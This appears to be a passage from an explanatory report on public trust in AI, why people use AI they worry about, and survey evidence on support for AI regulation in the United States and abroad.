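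Admitting to using AI can also damage trust in the person who used it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people learned that someone had used AI for their work. Trust fell by 16% when students heard that a teacher had used it for grading, and by 20% when clients heard that a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, so a designer who hides it avoids the loss of trust only until a client finds out.

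Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to using AI, both across countries and among individuals, including American students. They tended to see AI as less capable and less ethical, but were more likely to find it magical, particularly when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. For tasks without that appeal, such as analysing test results, people who knew more about AI were more receptive.

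Awe is another reason people use AI they worry about. A person can be amazed by a program and a little afraid of it. This suggests that teaching people how AI works could make them less amazed and so reduce some kinds of use, although many companies expect it to increase use.

### Trust and use in 47 countries

The largest study of both trust in AI and its use comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Sixty-six per cent used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

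The team also surveyed 17 of these countries in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. There, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, while the share who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Respondents came from online panels, so the figures for AI use are probably too high, but this affects the change over time less. KPMG sells advice on trustworthy AI, so it benefits from findings that trust is low.

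The study found that people with more AI training and knowledge trusted AI more and used it more. This seems to contradict Tully and colleagues, but Gillespie's team asked people how much they knew, while Tully's team tested them. Enthusiasts may overrate their own knowledge, and people who take a course in AI often already want to use it.

Laughlin reports the same combination of rising use and weak trust in more recent American data. Chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and the share of adults who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026. But ChatGPT's net trust score is 73 points in India and 80 in Nigeria, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. In Japan, use and trust have grown together, so wider use does not necessarily reduce trust.

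People can have high trust in AI and still worry about it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) cites nationally representative evidence of "vigilant trust", in which people expect benefits from AI but remain aware of its risks.

### Acceptance, bargain or resignation

People may use AI they worry about for at least three reasons. They may accept the product and worry only in the general way that drivers worry about traffic. They may find the product worth having on its present terms but want better ones. Or they may be resigned to using it because a company has built AI into something they already need or their employer insists on it.

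Some employers require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) shows how much such rules matter. When students on a computing course could choose whether to use AI for two essays, 59% and 69% did so in 2024, and 64% and 68% in 2025, with no significant change. Adoption increased in 2026, when the course made AI an expected part of the work, so the number of users that year would be a poor measure of the students' enthusiasm.

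Simple polls can't distinguish these readings, because accepting, bargaining and resigned users all tick "I use it". They should behave differently when their options change:

| Change | Acceptance | Bargain | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company adds an obvious off switch | Few use it | Few use it | Many use it |
| It offers better privacy for a small fee | Few pay | Many pay | Few pay, because they doubt the promise |
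| An employer stops requiring AI | Use continues | Use continues | Use falls |

The best way for a company to test whether customers want an AI feature or just keep the default would be to turn it on for a random half of them and off for the other half, and give everyone the same switch. Suppose that after a month 80% of the first half still had it on and 20% of the second half had turned it on. Roughly 20% of customers would then want the feature enough to turn it on, another 20% would dislike it enough to turn it off, and the remaining 60% would keep whichever setting they were given. Reporting that "80% use it" would be true of the first half but quite misleading, because the figure would include the 60% who just kept the default.

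Even this test would miss people who start out unwilling and get used to AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose between an AI and a human listener, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one for a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but it also shifted the preferences of people who had not. A user who was resigned in January may be willing by June, and a survey taken only in June would not show the change.

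On present evidence, the bargain seems to best describe most American chatbot users. They choose to open the program and usually say it helps them, yet most Americans want more control over AI and expect it to make their data less secure. Resignation probably plays a larger part when people read AI search summaries or use AI at work. In Laughlin's survey, 23% of adults agreed that AI companies were forcing their products on consumers, a sizeable minority for one item on a long checklist. Full acceptance looks more common in countries such as India and Nigeria, where both trust and use are high.

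### When worry stops people, and what companies do

Worry does stop some people from using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that more than half of Americans who don't use chatbots cite concern about their personal information as a major reason, though most of them also lack interest. The acceptance models would predict this, because even a small worry can outweigh an expected benefit that is close to zero. Worry also matters more when a mistake would be serious, as in the labelling experiments, or when people can easily get the same thing without AI.

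Some worried people avoid technology in general. A study by He used 2021 Pew data on 10,260 American adults to sort people into three groups by their level of concern about AI and about technologies that would enhance human abilities. The groups ranked in the same order on driverless cars, facial recognition, gene editing and other technologies. A better privacy policy for one chatbot may do little to reassure someone who is uneasy about all of these.

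People who already own a product can complain, and in 2025 and 2026 several companies gave way. In December 2025, owners of LG televisions found that an update had added an undeletable shortcut to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. LG promised to let them remove it. That month Amazon also withdrew AI-generated English dubbing from several anime titles on Prime Video after viewers and voice actors ridiculed it.

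Mozilla met objections when its new chief executive announced plans to turn Firefox into an AI browser. In February 2026 it added a setting that blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including future ones. After months of user complaints, Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons from Windows programs such as Notepad and Photos.

A price rise can turn mild annoyance with AI into a dispute. Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that the company had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to that plan.

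Most of these companies gave customers a way to avoid AI and kept developing it, as one would expect if they thought a minority objected strongly and the rest were content or indifferent. The cases don't show how large that minority is, because companies rarely publish how many people turn a feature off, and news outlets report reversals more often than features nobody minded.

Loud objections can also have little effect on use. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users protested on social media, and some said they had deleted the app. Duolingo later acknowledged that the reaction had slowed its growth somewhat, but it still had about 40% more daily users that spring than a year earlier.

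## What mixed attitudes mean for regulation

Someone who dislikes the chatbot on a new television can complain until the manufacturer offers a way to remove it. People have much less power over an insurer's claims software, a scammer with a cloned voice or a data centre that raises local electricity bills. Most Americans want the government to act on problems like these.

In September 2026, 86% of American adults told Quinnipiac University that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it; 74% thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling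 project, but pollsters that don't share its politics have found similar results.

In 2024 Pew asked Americans whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% chose "not far enough". Agreement bias can't explain this result, because the question contains no statement to agree with. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index, adds that in all 50 states more people fear too little regulation than too much.

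### The pace of AI

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. The table compares it with Pew's February survey by Gottfried and colleagues:

| AI is advancing or developing … | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 19% | 27% |
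| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not reported |

The "too quickly" figures are almost identical, although only Pew reports a large unsure group. People who are unsure about the pace may therefore mostly pick "about right" or "too slowly" when they have to choose. Even in AP-NORC's poll, only a little over a quarter of the public has no complaint about the speed of AI. However, the polls are seven months apart, and Park reports that worry about the pace had grown by October.

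Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, and 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down. Another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is well above the share who call the pace too fast in the other two polls. The option to stop included a reason, which probably made it more attractive.

### Why the support may be softer than it looks

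AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the US government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy this highly, compared with about half for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competition with China.

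Respondents could call every goal important, and many evidently did. At least 60% must have rated both human control and protecting workers as highly important. But a government that stops companies from replacing staff with AI may also slow the economic growth that most people want, and the poll doesn't show whether they would give up job protection or growth.

Quinnipiac's question does include a drawback, that the standards might slow development. But if most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, they would see a slowdown as a second benefit. A harder question would be whether people would accept safety standards that added $5 a month to the price of a chatbot or delayed a useful medical tool by a year. Support would surely fall below 86%, though nobody can tell from the existing polls how far.

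### Wanting rules while doubting the regulator

Most Americans want AI regulated but doubt that the government will do it well. In February, 67% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Quinnipiac found that 86% support safety standards. If both polls describe the same public, at least 53% of adults support safety standards but doubt the government's ability to regulate.

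People can consistently think the government should regulate AI while having little confidence that it will do so well, just as someone who thinks the local police are ineffective may still want burglary to be illegal.

Most people also distrust the companies that would be regulated. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. People who also distrust the government have to choose between regulation they doubt will work and no regulation.

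People can also report "little confidence" for opposite reasons. Some may expect officials to give in to the industry, which is a reason to want stronger rules, while others may expect clumsy rules that ruin good products, which is a reason to want fewer. Answers to Pew's 2024 question about regulation going too far or not far enough suggest that the first group is much larger.

Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside government and industry. The standards in Quinnipiac's poll were also described as "independent", which may have increased support for them. But someone, usually a government, has to appoint and pay the experts and punish companies that ignore them. An independent standards body could still help if people judge it by its conduct rather than by their opinion of the president.

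### How the parties changed places

Opinions of the regulator depend heavily on who is in power. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards it, who have little or no confidence in each institution:

| Little or no confidence in … | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
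| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. Doubt about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Doubt about companies stood at 59% in both years, even though the parties had moved apart by similar amounts. Democrats may have come to associate AI companies with Trump, since several technology executives attended his inauguration and his administration has resisted strict rules.

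Trust in the state as a regulator may also affect how people feel about AI itself. If it does, Democrats should have become more concerned about AI relative to Republicans after the 2024 election. Pew's figures fit this. Republicans used to be more concerned, but by 2025 the two parties were about level (50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats). However, Pew did not track the same people over time, and much else changed between the surveys.

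Question wording matters here too. In Pew's 2025 international survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online. Less than a year later, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to do so. Some Republicans may have lost faith in the meantime, but some may also find it easier to express trust in their country than confidence in its government.

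The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question:

| Poll, September–October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

The first row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Twice as many Republicans want more regulation as consider the risks very serious. Many of them may want modest rules against ordinary problems such as fraud or harm to children, which people can support without expecting a catastrophe.

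AP-NORC's results suggest that the parties could agree on human control, protecting workers and innovation, which similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated as highly important. They differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has argued against slowing AI because China would gain an advantage. However, competition with other countries was the goal that the fewest Americans rated as highly important, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

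### Whom people abroad trust

Outside the United States, people may live under rules written at home, or use products shaped by rules from Washington, Brussels or Beijing. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the median share who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively was 55%. For the three large powers, the medians given by Pew Research Center were:

| Regulator | Trust | Don't trust |
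|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead came partly from people outside the EU. The median was 54% in the nine member states surveyed and 48% in the other countries.

Pew's 2026 results seem to reverse this ranking. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, also reported the results in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026).

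But Pew seems to have asked the question only in places where it had not asked it before, so the new figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. CGTN's summary mentions 12 countries and regions, the same number by which the survey grew between 2025 and 2026. The places where China came first include Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey.

Another poll, of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British company Public First, was less favourable to China. Most respondents now thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

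These answers probably depend more on each power's general reputation than on its AI rules, which few people could describe. Moira Fagan of Pew linked China's results to its growing popularity in many middle-income countries. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties trust the United States more on AI and the EU less, which also seems to reflect general politics.

### Making people choose

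Because survey respondents can call everything important, a conjoint experiment makes them choose between two packages of features. A computer assembles the packages at random, so respondents sometimes have to give up one thing they want in order to get another.

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists in Sweden, used this method for AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. A typical choice looked like this:

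| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Someone who wants both safety rules and a government to write them has to choose between the two here. If she picks Proposal 1, safety apparently matters more to her than who writes the rules, although she may have picked it because she prefers national rules. We can't tell which from one choice, but over thousands of random pairs, safety appears equally often with each of the other features, so their influence averages out.

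The researchers then calculate how often people choose proposals with a given feature. If 10,000 proposals aim at safety and people choose 5,600 of them, the figure for safety is 56%. People must choose half of all proposals, so if equally many aim at innovation, the figure for innovation is 44%. Lundgren and Tallberg found this 12-point gap between safety and innovation. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national rules, were only about a quarter as large.

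Those gaps understate how often people preferred safety when they really had to choose. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, and a safety proposal facing another safety proposal wins half the time whatever people want. If *x* is how often safety beats innovation when the two meet, then

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x*

which makes *x* about 60%. The same calculation for government against technology firms gives about 53%. So people preferred safety fairly clearly, while their preference for government rules was barely better than a coin toss. For comparison, people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. (The order was random, so this habit doesn't bias the other results.)

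A 60–40 split is much closer than Quinnipiac's 86 to 9. The questions and countries differ, but some of the gap must exist because choosing safety in the experiment meant giving up a proposal that promoted innovation, which people also value. Even the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States and least in India and China. In China, this leaning could have been due to chance. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred rules set by governments, Brazilians slightly preferred rules set by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules over national ones, while the Chinese favoured national rules and Americans were undecided.

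### Who supports regulation

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Agreement bias may have raised these scores a little. Support was higher among older, better-educated and richer people, those who saw AI as risky, and those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people want regulation.

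Occupation, political ideology and trust in government did not predict support for regulation. The result for trust helps explain why low confidence in government does so little to reduce demand for rules. If job fears do lead people to want regulation, those fears are spread across occupations.

The finding about ideology is compatible with the gap between American parties. The researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined people from all seven countries. An American may identify strongly as a Democrat without being far to the left on those questions, and a difference in one country can disappear when all seven are averaged.

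Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation, company self-regulation and national freedom of action, is the least consistent with what people want. This conclusion is well supported on safety but weaker on whether rules should be national or international, because their American respondents had no clear preference between the two.

The study has other limits. It covers AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not chatbots or smart speakers. For workplace AI, people had no clear preference between government and company rules. The online panels had few less-educated members in some countries, so weighting could make one Indian respondent count as much as 17 average ones. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. The survey also gave no price for any of the proposals.

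### Where opinion stalls on its way to law

Although 86% of people support safety standards, Congress may not pass them, because popular policies often fail in the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and found that even those with 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time. They concluded that wealthy people and interest groups had far more influence than average citizens. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, which makes it hard to tell which group influences policy.

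Politicians have to consider how many votes an issue will change. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. Suppose 66% of voters want more regulation and 12% want less, but 2% of the first group and 15% of the second would change their vote over it. A candidate who supports regulation would gain about 1.3% of voters and lose 1.8%, despite agreeing with the majority.

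Money can have a similar effect. In August 2025, investors and executives including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic backs a rival group, Public First Action, as GZERO Media notes, and gave it $20 million in early 2026. (It has no connection with the polling company Public First.) The industry is divided, and some of its leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Voters may still hear more from either fund than from anyone who doesn't work in AI.

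The midterm elections of November 2026 were a poor way for voters to express a view on AI. Labow reports that five weeks before the elections, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The two-point difference between the parties is within the poll's margin of error. A voter who wanted stricter rules could not easily tell which party would deliver them, and a member of Congress could win or lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

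Public opinion seems to count for more when a proposal is simple and state officials of both parties object to it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Governors, attorneys general and child safety groups protested, and in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. The states kept their powers, but that December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

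### Data centres on the ballot

Voters can decide more directly whether a company may build a data centre near them. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

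Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's report on the measures, so these votes are not a clear measure of attitudes to everyday AI. People have objected to warehouses and power stations for similar reasons. The places that voted were also not typical, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote when many residents already object to a project.

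Feelings about AI may still have contributed. Euronews (2026) attributes much of the resistance to data centres to consumers who see no clear personal benefit, and reports resistance even where developers guarantee jobs. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that the national Annenberg survey also found opposition to nearby data centres, and that majorities in both parties thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI.

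Someone can vote against a local data centre and still use a chatbot without being inconsistent. If the town refuses, the company will probably build elsewhere, and the voter keeps both the chatbot and the quiet road. Voting is also more effective than giving up the chatbot, because a few hundred votes can stop a data centre, while one cancelled subscription changes nothing. A worried copywriter who uses AI because her refusal would save no jobs is in almost the opposite situation.

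If enough places refused, companies might have to pay more for computing power and charge more for chatbots. Voters mostly didn't have to weigh cheap AI against local burdens in these ballots, and they would have to only if such refusals raised prices.

### Rules that consumers already have

The EU has the broadest law. Its AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025, such as systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions and software that reads emotions at work or in schools. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Stricter duties, including human oversight, cover high-risk uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance. Those duties were also due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 because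 the technical standards companies need were not ready.

In the United States, most consumer rules on AI come from the states, and they tend to address one specific harm at a time:

| State | What the law does | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | Requires a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, to decide when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
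| Illinois | Bans AI from providing therapy | August 2025 |
| New York | Makes AI companions remind users that they are not human and respond to signs of self-harm | November 2025 |
| California | Sets similar duties for companion chatbots, with extra protection for minors | January 2026 |

These laws match public opinion quite closely. Among medical tasks, Americans most wanted no AI at all in decisions on insurance claims, and majorities trust only a human to give emotional support. Broader laws have had more trouble. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, but postponed it the next year after companies objected.

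Rules requiring disclosure of AI use are cheap and popular, but may do little. Someone who confides in a chatbot companion usually already knows it is a program. Disclosure helps more when people can act on it, for example by asking a doctor to check an AI diagnosis.

### Does regulation make people readier to use AI?

Supporters of regulation often argue that it is good for business, because people will use AI more once they trust it. In the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks.

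These are statements about what people would do, and the best test of a real law had less encouraging results. Paul Bauer and colleagues (2021) questioned a panel of Germans around May 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. They also told some randomly chosen participants about the law. Neither the comparison over time nor the comparison between informed and uninformed participants showed that the GDPR had increased trust in organisations that collect data. People may not have known what the law did for them, or may have noticed mainly the extra consent forms. The study covered only the short term, and trust could grow as regulators punish offenders.

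Differences between countries don't support a simple link between regulation and acceptance either. Generative AI use is far more common in Denmark than in Romania, although the same EU law applies in both. Trust in AI is higher in India and Nigeria than in most of Europe, though neither has rules as strict as the EU's. Income, education and attitudes to government probably matter so much more that any effect of regulation is hard to see.

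Some good evidence supports the opposite claim, that regulation keeps useful products from people. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left were surely junk or misused users' data. But the researchers found that the missing new apps would have included successful ones, so consumers lost products they would have liked.

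AI companies have also launched some products later in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Meta's AI assistant reached EU countries in March 2025, nearly a year after its wide release in the United States. Both delays were mainly due to privacy law rather than the AI Act. A delay of a few months does consumers little harm if they can use a rival product, and Europeans could already use ChatGPT.

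Rules could affect adoption more for some uses of AI than for others, a difference both sides tend to overlook. They could matter more where people now refuse AI because a mistake would be expensive, as with insurance decisions or agents that spend money. Distrust does not seem to keep many people from using chatbots, since at least a fifth of people in the Melbourne study used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Lack of interest is the major reason Americans most often give for not using chatbots, and regulators can do little about that.

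The privacy calculus, which compares a benefit with the expected loss, can show how a law could lead more people to use AI. Suppose a shopping agent saves someone $4 worth of time on each order, but has a 2% chance of wrongly buying something for $500 that she can't return. Her expected loss is $10, so she shops for herself. If a law limited her liability to $50, the expected loss would fall to $1 and she would use the agent, even if she trusted the company no more than before.

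American credit card holders have had protection of this kind since 1970, when Congress limited their liability for unauthorised charges to $50. It may not help much with AI agents, because a bank could argue that a customer who let an agent use the card had authorised whatever it bought.

A liability limit would also make the seller or the AI company pay for the agent's mistakes, and they would probably raise prices or refuse risky orders. If mistakes cost an average of $9 per order above the customer's share, as in this example, no company could offer the service for less than that, and the customer would still do better to shop for herself. The rule would increase adoption only if the agent made fewer mistakes, which the rule itself might push companies to achieve.
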